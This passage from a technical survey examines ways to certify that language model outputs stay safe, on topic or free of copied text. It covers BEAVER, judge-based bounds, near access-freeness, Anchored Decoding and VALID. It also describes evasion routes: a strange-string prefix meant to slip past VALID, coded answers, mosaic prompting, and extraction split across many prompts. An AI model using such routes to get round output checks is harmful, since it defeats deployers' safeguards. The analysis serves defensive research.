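| 3 | AA, 0.105 | AAB, 0.007 | AAA, 0.028 | 0.83 to 0.858 |

The lower bound is the total probability of finished responses that pass, and the upper bound is 1 minus the total probability of texts known to fail. The gap between them is the total probability of the unresolved texts. Every response has either been tested already or continues exactly one unresolved text, and the continuations of a text have the same total probability as the text itself. The bounds are therefore sound after every step, so a user can stop the search at any time.

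BEAVER expands the most probable unresolved text first and stops when none has a probability above a tolerance ε. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no other order reaches the tolerance in fewer forward passes. A text is never more probable than its beginning, so any method has to expand every unfinished text with a probability above ε, and BEAVER expands only those.

The gap between the bounds can remain large after the search reaches its tolerance, because the probabilities of many improbable texts can add up. In the paper's toy example, a model suggests commands for listing files, and the oracle forbids commands that delete files or change permissions. With ε = 0.08, the search stops after eight passes with bounds of 0.58 and 0.91, so the prompt remains unclassified. If the oracle also tests unfinished responses, it rejects forbidden commands as soon as they appear. The search then takes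 three fewer passes and the upper bound falls to 0.83, so the prompt is classified as risky.

Real vocabularies have around 150,000 tokens, so BEAVER keeps at most the 500 most probable tokens at each point, and fewer if they already cover 99% of the probability. It treats everything it drops as unresolved, which widens the gap between the bounds but keeps them sound.

### Results on five models

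Wadhwa and colleagues tested open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on 300 prompts for each of three tasks. Every prompt combined a request with a hostile system prompt, such as one claiming that insecure code is needed to test a security tool. In the privacy task, the model is given five names with email addresses and asked for a sixth person's. A response fails if it contains any of 3,294 addresses from the energy company Enron's published emails. In the code task, the model continues a C or C++ file from just before a line that a benchmark marks as insecure. In the toxicity task, it finishes a provocative sentence.

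The comparison method draws whole responses at random and tests each one. It adds the exact probability of every new passing response to the lower bound and subtracts that of every new failing response from the upper bound, so its bounds are also sound. Each method could use up to 2,500 forward passes per prompt on code and toxicity.

| Model | Code: risky / safe / open | Code: open with sampling | Toxicity: risky / safe / open | Toxicity: open with sampling |
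|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 103 / 54 / 143 | 183 | 54 / 142 / 104 | 158 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 117 / 59 / 124 | 174 | 281 / 1 / 18 | 248 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 120 / 19 / 161 | 207 | 262 / 0 / 38 | 268 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 97 / 57 / 146 | 176 | 93 / 74 / 133 | 232 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 155 / 25 / 120 | 149 | 279 / 1 / 20 | 266 |

On code, BEAVER certified 1.2 times as many risky prompts as sampling did. On toxicity it certified 7.6 times as many, with less than a quarter of the forward passes.

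The search order explains little of that second figure. Wadhwa and colleagues also tried expanding unresolved texts at random, in proportion to their probability. On the two models they tested, this changed the number of risky prompts by at most two, though it took up to 2.4 times as many passes. The larger advantage probably comes from testing unfinished responses. When BEAVER finds a toxic opening, it rules out all its continuations at once, whereas the sampling method rules out only the one response it drew. A sampling method that also tested openings would have been a stronger baseline.

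A statistical certificate would also settle many of these prompts quickly. Suppose a prompt passes 30% of the time, close to the average upper bound of 0.317 for Gemma on toxicity. Sampling ten responses takes at most 320 forward passes, compared with BEAVER's average of 595 for that model, and about three would pass. A prompt that passes 90% of the time would produce three or fewer passes in ten responses only about once in 110,000 trials. Certifying a prompt as safe takes 36 responses that all pass, if a 95% confidence interval is enough. BEAVER has the advantage that its bounds carry no sampling error, though Wadhwa and colleagues note that the probabilities their software returned varied slightly between runs.

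The two methods almost always agreed on privacy, but sampling needed 13 times as many passes because it kept drawing the same few addresses. Each model was risky on 145 to 162 of the 300 prompts. Because these counts are so similar, the models may have been guessing. Many of the addresses follow from the name and domain shown in the prompt, and the oracle can't distinguish a good guess from a memorised address.

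Many prompts remained unresolved, and lowering the tolerance ε narrowed the gap only slowly. For Qwen3-4B on toxicity, the average gap was 0.268 at ε = 0.01, 0.224 at 0.001 and 0.178 at 0.0001, while the number of passes rose from 82 to 561 to 4,068. If both trends continued, reaching a gap of 0.01 would take about five million passes per prompt. On prompts like these, this search can't show a deployer that failures are rarer than one in a thousand.

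### Bounding harm from below

Some harmful responses are too rare for ordinary tests to produce. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five models 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its most likely response, a judge found it harmful for 1.6% of the requests. When the model sampled 10,000 random responses to each request, the judge found at least one harmful response for 74.0% of them. The second figure is sensitive to the judge's mistakes, since a judge that wrongly flags one harmless response in 10,000 would flag at least one response for 63% of requests even if every response were harmless.

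*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds* searches for such responses and adds up their exact probabilities. In the three-token example, if B counts as harmful, finding B and AB proves a harm probability of at least 0.1 + 0.035 = 0.135. The researchers guide the search with the model's internal vectors. They average the vectors for 64 harmful and 64 harmless responses to the prompt, then favour texts whose vectors point from the harmless average towards the harmful one. Poor guidance makes the search find less, but the bound stays sound because it counts only the texts found, each with its exact probability.

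The method can prove that a model is dangerous but not that it is safe, because it computes only a lower bound on the probability of harm. If the search finds no harmful responses, that bound is zero, which holds for every model. Proving that harm is rare requires an upper bound, which only finished harmless responses can lower. The method does not add up the probabilities of those responses.

In one experiment, the researchers asked Llama-3.2-3B for bomb ingredients and counted a response as harmful if it named any of three chemicals. With a budget of 1,000 tokens at temperature 1, they proved that the probability of a harmful response was at least 4 × 10⁻⁷. Random sampling with the same budget found no harmful responses, giving a 95% confidence interval of 0 to 0.052. The upper end of that interval is about five orders of magnitude above the proven lower bound.

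The best lower bound from another experiment, on Phi-4, was 3 × 10⁻¹⁴. A bound this small is barely informative because softmax gives every token a probability above zero, so a model that samples from its whole vocabulary can produce any text with some tiny probability. The researchers restricted sampling to the 10 or 20 most likely tokens, which makes a positive bound slightly more meaningful, but a user would still have to ask trillions of times before a risk of that size mattered.

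Wadhwa and colleagues reimplemented this method and gave it BEAVER's budget on 50 prompts per task. For Gemma-3-12B on toxicity, the method certified 20 prompts as risky and BEAVER certified 47. For Qwen3-4B, the counts were 6 and 8. However, "risky" meant a failure probability above 10%, and the method was designed for much rarer harm.

Angell and colleagues estimate the probability of rare harmful responses instead of bounding it. They alter the model's internal vectors to make it less safe, sample from the altered model, and weight each harmful response by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. For example, a harmful response with probability 0.0001 in the original and 0.1 in the altered model counts as 0.001 of a harmful response. Their estimates matched those from brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The estimate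 is correct on average, but a single run can be far too low if the altered model rarely produces the kinds of harmful responses the original tends to give. A user can compare the estimate with the proven lower bound, which does not depend on the altered model but may also be far below the true probability.

### Model checking with temporal logic

Model checkers are established tools for verifying systems that move at random between a finite number of states. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) applies one to text. Each state is a text, and adding a token moves the system to another state. A user-supplied function gives each text a whole number, such as a sentiment score or a count of male minus female words. Queries are written in PCTL, a logic for statements about random processes over time, where P(F φ) is the probability that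 φ eventually holds and P(G φ) is the probability that it always holds.

For these simple queries, PCTL adds only convenience, since an oracle could check every prefix of the response in turn. With nested queries, one can also ask for the probability that the response ever reaches a point from which harm is more than 50% likely. Whether a response reaches such a point depends on the model's probabilities as well as the text. Gross and colleagues don't test queries of this kind.

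To limit the number of states, the method keeps only the most probable tokens at each step, stopping when their combined probability reaches α or their number reaches k. It assigns all the remaining probability to one dead-end state with a placeholder value. It then computes the query exactly for this reduced model, not for the original language model.

For the opening "The player won because", with five more tokens, α = 0.8 and k = 15, the reported probability that Mistral-7B's text leans male is 3.65%. In the worst case, five steps at 0.8 retain only 0.8⁵ = 33% of the probability, so the true figure is at least 3.65% but could be as high as 71%, or higher if the 15-token limit cut any list short. Gemma-7B's result of zero on the same query doesn't prove that the model avoids gendered text.

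The reduction could preserve the guarantee if the tool also reported how much probability ended up in the dead-end state. Adding that probability to the result would give an upper bound, as BEAVER does with the tokens it drops. For an "always" query, the reported figure is a lower bound only if the placeholder value counts as a failure.

The computation required is a further obstacle. The Mistral-7B query needed 255,085 states and about 13 hours for five tokens. Gross and colleagues reached ten tokens only by reducing α to 0.6 and k to 3, which could retain as little as 0.6% of the probability.

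### Translating the model into an automaton

BEAVER and the PCTL method explore the responses one by one. A weighted automaton, a machine with a numerical weight on each move between states, can describe infinitely many texts at once. The weight of a text is the product of the weights along its path, or the sum of these products if the text has several paths.

The three-token model is such an automaton if its probabilities after A never change. Let p be the probability that a response contains no B, given that it has just produced an A. The model stops with probability 0.75 and returns to the same state with probability 0.2, so

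p = 0.75 + 0.2p,

which gives p = 0.9375. From the start, the probability of passing is 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.9375 = 0.856. One equation covers responses of every length, and the answer lies inside all of BEAVER's intervals.

Agarwal and colleagues propose translating a transformer into an automaton in two stages. They first rewrite a single attention layer as a recurrent network, which reads a text one token at a time and keeps running totals. The network computes these totals for one fixed query vector, but that vector comes from the last token, which the network has not yet read. Keeping separate totals for every token in the vocabulary would solve this but require considerably more memory.

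The second stage builds a table of the network's outputs. Rows are possible beginnings of a text, columns are possible endings, and each entry is the output for the two joined together. If the table has rank r (all its rows are linear combinations of r of them), an automaton with r states reproduces the outputs exactly. The full table is infinite and unlikely to have low rank, so the method limits text length and approximates the table by one of low rank.

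In principle, a guarantee can still hold after both approximations. If the probabilities that the automaton and the model assign to texts differ by a total of D, the probability of any property differs by at most D, so the bounds remain valid if widened by D. However, Agarwal and colleagues bound the error for each text separately, and these errors add up. With GPT-2's vocabulary, there are 2.5 billion texts of up to two tokens. Keeping the total below 0.01 would require an average error below 4 × 10⁻¹² per text, and the table would have more than 10¹⁸ entries. They acknowledge that they have not run the method on a real transformer and that the computation it needs grows exponentially with the length of the text.

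They also propose a test that compares samples from a model with a known automaton. If the two are close, a user can verify the automaton and transfer the result to the model, with a stated confidence and without access to the weights. Their formula requires more than a hundred million samples even for texts of up to two tokens. Their theorem is also too strong, because it requires the test to accept every model closer than ε and reject every model further away, while the underlying procedure only separates distances below ε/3 from distances above ε.

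### Longer responses and other prompts

Wadhwa and colleagues limit responses to 16 tokens in their privacy experiments and 32 in their code and toxicity experiments. A prompt that is safe at one of these limits may be risky when responses are even one token longer, whereas a risky prompt remains risky at any longer limit if later tokens cannot undo a violation.

The search needs fewer than L/ε forward passes for a limit of L tokens, so this bound grows only linearly as the limit rises. But the search resolves less of the total probability at higher limits. Suppose each token of the most likely response has a probability of 0.9. After 66 tokens, the response's probability is below 0.001, so a search with a tolerance of ε = 0.001 abandons it if it hasn't ended by then. If the probability of every response falls below the tolerance before the response ends, the lower bound stays at zero.

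A pass is harder to certify than a failure, because one toxic phrase is enough to fail a response, while a pass requires the complete text. Wadhwa and colleagues had this problem with reasoning models, which write a chain of reasoning before they answer. The chain is too long to search, so they sampled 50 chains for each of ten prompts per task and ran BEAVER on the answers alone. On toxicity, 301 chains from Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking ended in a decision to refuse, but only one of the answers that followed was certified safe, because a refusal has many possible phrasings, each too improbable to resolve. On code, the answer was risky after 49% of the chains whose draft code had passed the oracle. In the cases they inspected, the draft had stopped just before the insecure line, so the risky answer did not reflect a change of approach.

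All of these methods also apply to one fixed prompt at a time. A user can rerun BEAVER on another prompt, and Wadhwa and colleagues run it on random samples of prompts, but a result for one prompt doesn't carry over to another. When Gross and colleagues replaced "player" with near-synonyms in the prompt "The player won because", "athlete" and "champ" made male-leaning text much more likely than "contestant" and "jock" did. Angell and colleagues found that harmless-looking rewrites of a request could change the probability of a harmful response by several orders of magnitude. BEAVER also needs the model's probabilities, which rules out most models behind a paid service.

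## What can stand in for harmful, true or on topic

An oracle is easy to write when the rule is a list of forbidden commands or email addresses. Deployers usually want to check properties such as whether a response is harmless, true or on topic. These are harder to check because they depend on what the text means, and nobody has a complete formal definition of any of them.

Some researchers train a model to judge whether output is harmful, true or on topic, then prove how often it would reject the output. Others choose a reference model whose output they trust and limit how much more likely the deployed model can be than the reference model to produce the same text. Sceptics argue that no program can decide whether text has such properties.

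### Certifying relative to a judge

The oracle for harm can be a judge. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* also allows a team of human moderators, but two moderators can disagree about the same text, so they do not meet Wadhwa and colleagues' requirement that an oracle be deterministic.

Once the judge is fixed, a response counts as harmful exactly when the judge flags it. But a chatbot's users care about actual harm, so the proof needs separate evidence that connects the judge's verdicts to it.

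Let J be the event that the judge flags a response and H the event that the response is harmful. The judge's catch rate r is the probability of J given H. Every harmful response that the judge catches is also a flagged response, so

P(J) ≥ r × P(H), and therefore P(H) ≤ P(J) / r.

If a verifier proves that the judge flags at most 1% of responses, and the judge catches 80% of harmful ones, then at most 1.25% of responses are harmful. The limit rises to 2% if the judge catches 50%, and to 10% if it catches 10%. If the catch rate could be as low as 1%, the limit is 100%, so the proof doesn't rule out any rate of harm. Wadhwa and colleagues count a prompt as safe if at least 90% of responses pass, which gives a limit of 12.5% for a judge that catches 80%.

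To conclude that a model gives too many harmful responses, we need to know what share of the responses flagged by the judge are truly harmful. If the judge flags more than 10% of responses and half of those are truly harmful, more than 5% of responses are harmful. A judge that raises many false alarms can make a harmless model look risky.

The catch rate has to hold for this model's responses to this prompt, but a published rate is usually an average over many texts from other sources. A model tends to answer a given prompt in similar ways, so a judge may catch nearly all of its harmful answers to that prompt or nearly none. An average of 80% could mean that the judge catches every harmful answer on four prompts out of five and none on the fifth. A certificate for the fifth prompt would then be worthless, but its numbers would look the same as those for the other prompts.

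Training the model against the judge can also lower the judge's catch rate. Suppose 5 in 100 responses are harmful and the judge catches 4 of them. If the developer trains the model until the judge flags nothing, the model may still produce the kind of harmful response that the judge misses. The judge would then catch none of the remaining harmful responses, and anyone still assuming a catch rate of 80% would wrongly estimate that there are none.

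People could measure the judge's misses by reading responses that it didn't flag. To show with 95% confidence that at most 0.25% of these responses are harmful, they would have to read about 1,200 and find no harm. Adding the 1% that the judge may flag gives the same limit of 1.25%. But reading 240 random responses and finding no harm would establish that limit with the same confidence, without any judge or proof. A judge saves work only if its catch rate stays the same from one prompt to the next.

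### A stand-in for truth

Judging truth requires information from outside the response. *Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) scores generated biographies with FActScore, which breaks a text into single claims and calculates the share that web search results support.

To turn this into an oracle, a verifier would have to fix the search results and the program that splits the text, and choose a passing score. "True" would mean "supported by these pages", so the verifier would reject correct claims that the pages leave out and accept common errors that they repeat. The score also doesn't penalize omissions, so a biography of one well-supported sentence could score 100%.

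### Comparing with a model that never read the work

Copyright law has a similar problem, because no formula determines when one text is "substantially similar" to another. Under American law, a plaintiff must show this similarity and also show that the defendant had access to the original, so two poets who have never read each other's work may lawfully write the same poem. *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023) uses the idea of access to avoid defining similarity.

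For each copyrighted work C, let safe_C be a model trained without access to C. A model p is k-near access-free if, for every prompt x, every response y and every work C,

p(y | x) ≤ 2^k × safe_C(y | x).

Having read the work may therefore make any response at most 2^k times more likely. Now let E be any set of responses. Adding up both sides over all the responses in E gives

p(E | x) ≤ 2^k × safe_C(E | x).

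Let E be the set of responses that are substantially similar to C. If safe_C produces a response in E with probability 10⁻³⁰ and k is 10, then p does so with probability at most about 10⁻²⁷. The inequality holds for every set of responses, so nobody has to specify which ones belong to E. The user does have to believe that a model without access to C would almost never produce a response in E. This is plausible for long passages, because the probability of an accidental match falls exponentially with length.

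It is false if the user pastes the work into the prompt and asks the model to print it, since safe_C would then print it too. Vyas and colleagues consider this acceptable and compare it to pasting text into a word processor.

Training a separate model for every work would be far too expensive. Vyas and colleagues instead split the training data into two halves, with each copyrighted work in only one of them, and train a model on each half. Call these models q₁ and q₂. For any work, at least one of them has never read it. The combined model is

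p(y | x) = min( q₁(y | x), q₂(y | x) ) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Since the minimum is never larger than either q₁ or q₂, p is at most 1/Z times as likely as either model to give any response, so k = log₂(1/Z).

Suppose each model reproduces a work from its own half of the data 50% of the time and otherwise produces ordinary text, with the same probabilities as the other model. The minimum is zero for both works, because one of the models never produces it. For ordinary text, the minimum is half the usual probability, so Z is 0.5 and k is 1. The combined model never reproduces either work, although each component reproduces one of them half the time.

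The method fails for a work that appears in both halves, because both models may have memorised it. Famous books are quoted in many places, so removing exact duplicates isn't enough. Vyas and colleagues suggest grouping the data by content or author before splitting it, and they extend the method to works that appear a limited number of times.

Computing Z would mean adding up the probabilities of all possible responses. A more practical version draws responses from an ordinary model trained on all the data until it finds one whose probability is at most 2^k times its probability under each reference model. If the method keeps a share ν of the responses, each kept response becomes 1/ν times more likely, so the guarantee weakens from k to k + log₂(1/ν). This makes the guarantee weakest on the prompts for which users most need it. On a prompt that makes the model recite a memorised passage,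 for example, the method might keep only one response in a thousand, which adds about 10 to k and requires a thousand draws on average.

*Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) proves that a model can satisfy near access-freeness and still enable verbatim copying. It argues that the definition protects against a single prompt that is independent of the training data, but not against many prompts or a single prompt built from a work's ideas, which copyright does not cover.

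The definition limits each response separately, so it may not prevent copying spread over many prompts. Suppose the reference model gives a passage a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. A user asks for it in 100 pieces, pasting in the earlier pieces each time, and the reference model gives each new piece a probability of 2⁻¹⁰. With k = 10, the limit for each piece is 2¹⁰ × 2⁻¹⁰ = 1, so the definition allows the model to recite the entire passage.

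### Spending the budget token by token

He and colleagues combine a large model trained on copyrighted text with a small one trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text. They set a limit K on the total departure from the small model over the response, and also limit the departure at each token. They measure departure by the KL divergence, the average of log(p/safe) over tokens drawn from p, where p is the next-token distribution being used and safe is the small model's. Because the divergences of successive tokens add up to the divergence of the entire response, limiting each step limits the total.

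At each step, the method mixes the two distributions:

p ∝ safe^w × risky^(1−w),

with the smallest w that stays within the available budget. When the models agree, the mixture costs almost nothing and the unspent budget carries over to later tokens. The method also deducts an amount at the start if the prompt contains tokens that the large model finds far more predictable than the small one does, as the opening line of a famous novel would. He and colleagues found that most copying starts early in a response, which is why they make the start stricter.

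They tested six pairs of models on excerpts from 16 copyrighted novels. They define excess copying as the large model's copying minus the small model's, and report the setting with the best quality among those that removed at least 75% of it. The table shows results for one pair, a small model with 1.8 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 70 billion. TokenSwap, which lets the small model choose among common words such as "the", is the strongest competing method for this pair.

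| Method | Biography claims supported | Fluency, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Small model alone | 9% | 3.0 |
| TokenSwap | 44% | 3.77 |
| Anchored Decoding | 53% | 4.02 |

The method slowed the large model by a factor of about 1.1. The copying figures come from tests and are not certified. Up to a quarter of the excess copying can remain.

He and colleagues describe the certificate, the limit K, as an average-case guarantee. This kind of guarantee can allow rare but serious copying. For example, a passage of 250 tokens, each with probability 1/16 under the small model, has probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. A model that recites the passage 1% of the time and otherwise imitates the small model has a KL divergence of about 9.9 bits from the small model. A limit of 10 bits on the whole distribution would allow this.

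The step-by-step accounting is stricter than the definition. It deducts the bits each token uses in the response the system is actually generating, and copying a token with near-certainty uses nearly the full 4 bits. Reciting the passage even 1% of the time would use almost 1,000 bits in each response that recites it, so a budget of 10 bits prevents it. He and colleagues also tested a version that limits the largest ratio instead of the average, which produced more fluent but less factual text.

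The tested budgets ranged from 0.1 to 20 per token, or 20 to 4,000 for a 200-token response. Even a budget of 1 bit per token allows some copying. A 50-token passage of the same kind uses 200 bits, and a 200-token response that copies nothing in its first 150 tokens can have enough budget left to recite the passage at the end.

He and colleagues warn that the guarantee isn't a legal certification and that its meaning depends on the small model being free of copyrighted material.

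### Keeping a chatbot on topic

A health service might want its chatbot to answer medical questions but not help people commit tax fraud. *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) gives this example and adapts the reference-model approach to it. The reference, G, is a small model trained only on text about the permitted topic. Unlike the references in the copyright methods, G never receives the prompt, so a jailbreak cannot change the probability G assigns to a response.

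Their algorithm, VALID, works as follows. The main model L proposes a response y of N tokens. VALID accepts it if

L(y | x) ≤ 2^(kN) × G(y),

and otherwise asks for another proposal, up to T times. If it rejects all of them, the system declines to answer.

The proof takes two steps. In any one attempt, the system can return y only if L proposes it and VALID accepts it. If y fails the test, this never happens. If y passes, it happens with probability L(y | x), which is at most 2^(kN) × G(y). With T attempts, the total is at most T times as large, so for every prompt x

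P(system returns y | x) ≤ T × 2^(kN) × G(y).

The copyright method keeps drawing responses until it accepts one, so its guarantee weakens on prompts where it rejects most of them. A method can avoid this by limiting its attempts and declining to answer if it rejects them all.

Suppose k is 5 and T is 1. If G assigns a 20-token off-topic response an average probability of 0.001 per token, the bound is (32 × 0.001)²⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰. If G assigns a 20-token on-topic response an average probability of 0.05 per token, the bound is 1.6²⁰, which is far above 1 and so imposes no limit. The bound should allow this because the system has to be able to give on-topic responses.

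The threshold grows with length because the ratio between the two models' probabilities does. In an example by Emde and colleagues, L gives every token a probability of 0.1, while G gives 0.05 to on-topic tokens and 0.01 to off-topic ones. The ratio is 2 per token for on-topic text and 10 for off-topic. A ten-token on-topic response has a total ratio of 1,024, higher than the 1,000 of a three-token off-topic one. A single threshold for all lengths can't separate these two responses correctly, but any per-token threshold between 2 and 10 can.

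The tests of VALID covered Shakespeare, computer science news and medical questions. The medical system used Llama-3-8B as L and a G with 184 million parameters. With k set so that VALID rejected 10% of on-topic responses, the bound was below 10⁻¹⁰ for 95% of off-topic test responses in each setting.

The next table shows how accuracy on PubMedQA, a set of medical research questions, falls as the guarantee gets stricter. The bound had to hold for every off-topic response in the test set. An answer counts only if L gets it right and VALID accepts the correct question-answer pair.

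| Largest probability allowed for any off-topic test response | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No limit | 73.4% |
| 10⁻⁵ | 66.7% |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 47.7% |

A G trained on narrow data isn't good enough to replace L, but it only has to tell on-topic text from other text.

### The difference between one response and all of them

Emde and colleagues suggest that a service that handles 10 requests per second and can tolerate one off-topic response per year should set the bound at about 10⁻⁹. But the certificate limits the probability of each off-topic response separately, and there are many ways to explain tax fraud. If an attacker's prompt could produce a million different explanations, each with probability 10⁻⁹, the model would produce one of them once in a thousand attempts. At 10 such requests per second, that is about 315,000 a year.

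Emde and colleagues acknowledge that adding up the bounds over all off-topic responses is infeasible. The sum would probably be useless anyway. For off-topic responses of 20 tokens, with k = 5 and T = 1, it is 2¹⁰⁰ times the total probability that G gives to such responses. It would be informative only if G wrote off-topic text of that length less than once in 10³⁰ attempts, which is unlikely for any trained model. The copyright bound does cover whole sets of responses, because it allows a fixed number of bits per response. VALID allows k bits per token, which makes the test accurate at all lengths but also makes the total very loose.

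The certificate also covers only the off-topic responses in a test set, because nobody can list every off-topic response. An attacker can look for one outside the set that has a high probability under G. Emde and colleagues give the example of asking the chatbot to repeat a strange string before explaining how to build a bomb. The string might lead G to assign a high probability to the rest of the response. They consider this attack hard, since G was never trained on anything about bombs and the attacker can observe only whether the system answers.

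G also makes mistakes because it doesn't take the prompt into account. "Once a year" is a good answer to a question about how often to file a tax report, but G would accept it equally as an answer to "How often should I shower?" G also captures little of a sentence's meaning. Emde and colleagues say that it may be unable to tell a sentence from a similar one with the opposite meaning, so VALID can keep a model from answering on other topics but probably can't make its on-topic answers correct.

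### Why these bounds hold for every prompt

The certificates for word substitutions and norm balls cover the neighbourhood of one text. Near access-freeness and VALID cover every prompt and work with models of 70 billion parameters, because they change how the system produces text instead of analysing the network. The proof for VALID assumes nothing about L except that it gives each response a probability, so it would hold even if L were badly trained or malicious.

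| Method | Reference model | Does the reference read the prompt? | Budget | What the bound covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection method of Vyas and colleagues | models trained on separate parts of the data | yes | k bits per response, more if it rejects many | any set of responses |
| Anchored Decoding | small model trained on openly licensed text | yes | K per response, spent token by token | average divergence, or any set of responses in the stricter version |
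| VALID | small model trained on on-topic text | no | k bits per token | each response separately |

The certificate therefore applies only to the complete system, and someone who downloads the large model's weights can run it without the protection. Wadhwa and colleagues make the same objection to filters in general, which is one reason they verify the model itself. Vyas and colleagues accept the limitation for copyright, because a model whose weights contain its entire training set may not infringe if it never outputs the protected parts.

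A system that refuses every request would also satisfy these bounds, so the guarantee doesn't establish that the system is useful. Usefulness has to be measured with tests such as PubMedQA.

He and colleagues suggest that a trusted reference could also enforce safety policies. This would require a collection of texts that has already been sorted. For copyright, a deployer can sort most texts by licence. For a topic, the deployer can start from an existing collection, such as medical abstracts. Harm is more difficult because dangerous information also appears in respectable sources. A reference model trained on medical texts that mention lethal doses would learn about them, and a bound relative to that model would permit responses that mention them too. The definition of harm would then depend on thousands of decisions about which texts to include, and would be harder to check than a written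 rule.

### Whether a program can decide at all

*LLM Censorship* (2023) argues that the whole approach is mistaken. It distinguishes syntactic censorship, which restricts the form of a text, from semantic censorship, which restricts its meaning. It concludes that semantic censorship of a model's output is impossible because models can follow instructions, and that the problem "can be undecidable".

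A yes-or-no question is undecidable if no program can answer it correctly in every case. The classic example is whether a given program will ever stop. Because that question is undecidable, many other questions about what programs do are too. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program will delete a file. To find out whether some program Q ever stops, where Q itself deletes nothing, we could run the checker on a new program that runs Q and then deletes a file. The new program deletes a file exactly when Q stops, so the checker's result would tell us whether Q stops. No program can determine this for every Q, so the checker can't exist.

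This argument only works if there are infinitely many possible programs. A chatbot's responses have a maximum length, so there are finitely many of them. A program could therefore look up the correct verdict for each response in a table, which makes every property of these responses, including harm, decidable in principle.

Nobody could write out a table that long. It would also need a correct verdict for each response, although people disagree about many of them. These are serious obstacles to writing the property down, but they don't make it undecidable. A judge is meant to replace the table with a much smaller program that makes some mistakes, and undecidability doesn't limit how few it can make.

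For generated code, "this program never deletes a file, whatever its input" is an exact definition, but no general method can decide whether it holds for every program. A very short program could search for a counterexample to an unproven mathematical conjecture and delete every file if it found one, so it would be harmful only if the conjecture were false. A table of verdicts for short programs exists mathematically, but no one has a systematic way to fill it in.

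Code verifiers get around this by checking an easier property. They can run the program on chosen inputs with a time limit, which misses whatever happens later or on other inputs. They can also reject every program they can't prove harmless, which blocks some harmless ones.

The claim about following instructions raises a separate difficulty. A user could ask for the answer in a code that the prompt defines, and an oracle given only the response could not decode it. Giving the oracle the prompt as well supplies the code, and the number of prompt-response pairs is still finite, but a judge may be too weak to decode the answer. VALID would probably reject the coded answer anyway, because a model trained on medical text would give it a very low probability unless the coded message looked like medical sentences.

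*LLM Censorship* also describes mosaic prompting, in which a user combines several permissible responses into something impermissible. No property of a single response can rule this out. A deployer could apply the oracle to an entire conversation, or give each account a single budget of bits for all its responses, which would stop the piece-by-piece copying described above. But the user could still collect the pieces through several accounts or from several companies' models.

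*LLM Censorship* concludes that developers should treat the problem as a computer security problem and adapt security methods for controlling risk. For generated code, this could mean running the program where it has no permission to delete files. The property to verify would then concern permissions, which have exact definitions, rather than the meaning of the generated text.

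## Certifying a region and a text property together

Most certificates over an input region concern a label, a score or a single token, and the verifiers that test whole responses start from one fixed prompt. Ruling out jailbreaks requires both at once. Let μ_x(y) be the probability that the model answers prompt x with response y. The joint claim is

for every x in X, (sum of μ_x(y) over all responses y that satisfy Φ) ≥ τ,

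where X is the input region, Φ is the oracle and τ is the threshold. One prompt in X with a passing probability below τ makes the claim false. Attackers look for exactly that prompt, so a good average over X gives little protection.

A deployer can make the claim true without a verifier by running Φ on every response and replacing each failure with a fixed refusal. If the refusal passes Φ, the claim holds with τ = 1 for every prompt. But the deployer needs an oracle that takes little enough compute to run on every response, and anyone who has the weights can run the model without the filter. The joint claim is difficult to establish for a model without such a filter.

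### How much of the claim each method covers

Two papers address the claim in different ways. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (2026) uses PRISM, an established model checker, to test temporal-logic queries on one input at a time, then reports what share of an input population meets each criterion. Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence*, consider whole conversations in which an attacker can alter every message. The table compares both with the methods from earlier sections.

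| Method | Prompts covered | Output covered | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds of Jia and colleagues | every text in a substitution set | a label | small, specially trained networks |
| Masking certificate in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* | every text within about two token changes | a detector's decision | needs a very low threshold |
| Cheng and colleagues | every text within a few token changes to the user's message | refuse or comply | the proof does not support the published radii |
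| Erase-and-check | a harmful prompt plus any suffix of up to d tokens | a filter's decision | no protection for prompts the filter misses |
| Ghitu and Wicker | one prompt, for every training set within k changes | opening tokens, or a listed harmful phrase | no protection against changed prompts |
| BEAVER of Wadhwa and colleagues | one prompt, or a random sample | the whole response, up to 32 tokens | many prompts stay unresolved |
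| *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* | one input at a time, then a share of a population | the whole output | no claim about every input |
| SmoothLLM | prompts with a k-unstable attack suffix | the whole response | a defender can't tell which suffixes are k-unstable |
| Reference-model bounds, such as VALID | every prompt | the whole response | relative to another model's probabilities |
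| Liu and colleagues | messages within five character edits, at every turn | every response in the conversation | estimates stand in for worst cases |

### Why bound propagation does not extend to generation

Bound propagation takes a region through a network once, but a chatbot runs its network again after every token, with the new token added to the input. Suppose a verifier starts from a box around a prompt and can prove only that the next token is A or B. Some points in the box lead to A and others to B, and the boundary between them depends on the whole network, so neither set is a box. The verifier can soundly continue with two copies of the full box, one followed by A and one by B. If two candidates remain at every step, a 100-token response needs 2¹⁰⁰ copies, about 10³⁰. Sampling makes this worse, because every prompt can then lead to any token in the vocabulary.

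The verifier could instead enclose the embeddings of A and B in one box, as the synonym methods do. For half of the tokens in BERT-tiny, a box that also contains a second token's embedding needs a radius at least 25 times the radii certified for that model.

Following a single response avoids the branching, but errors still compound because the response's probability is a product with one factor per token. If a verifier bounds each factor only to within 5%, the probability of a 100-token response is uncertain by a factor of 1.05¹⁰⁰, or about 131.

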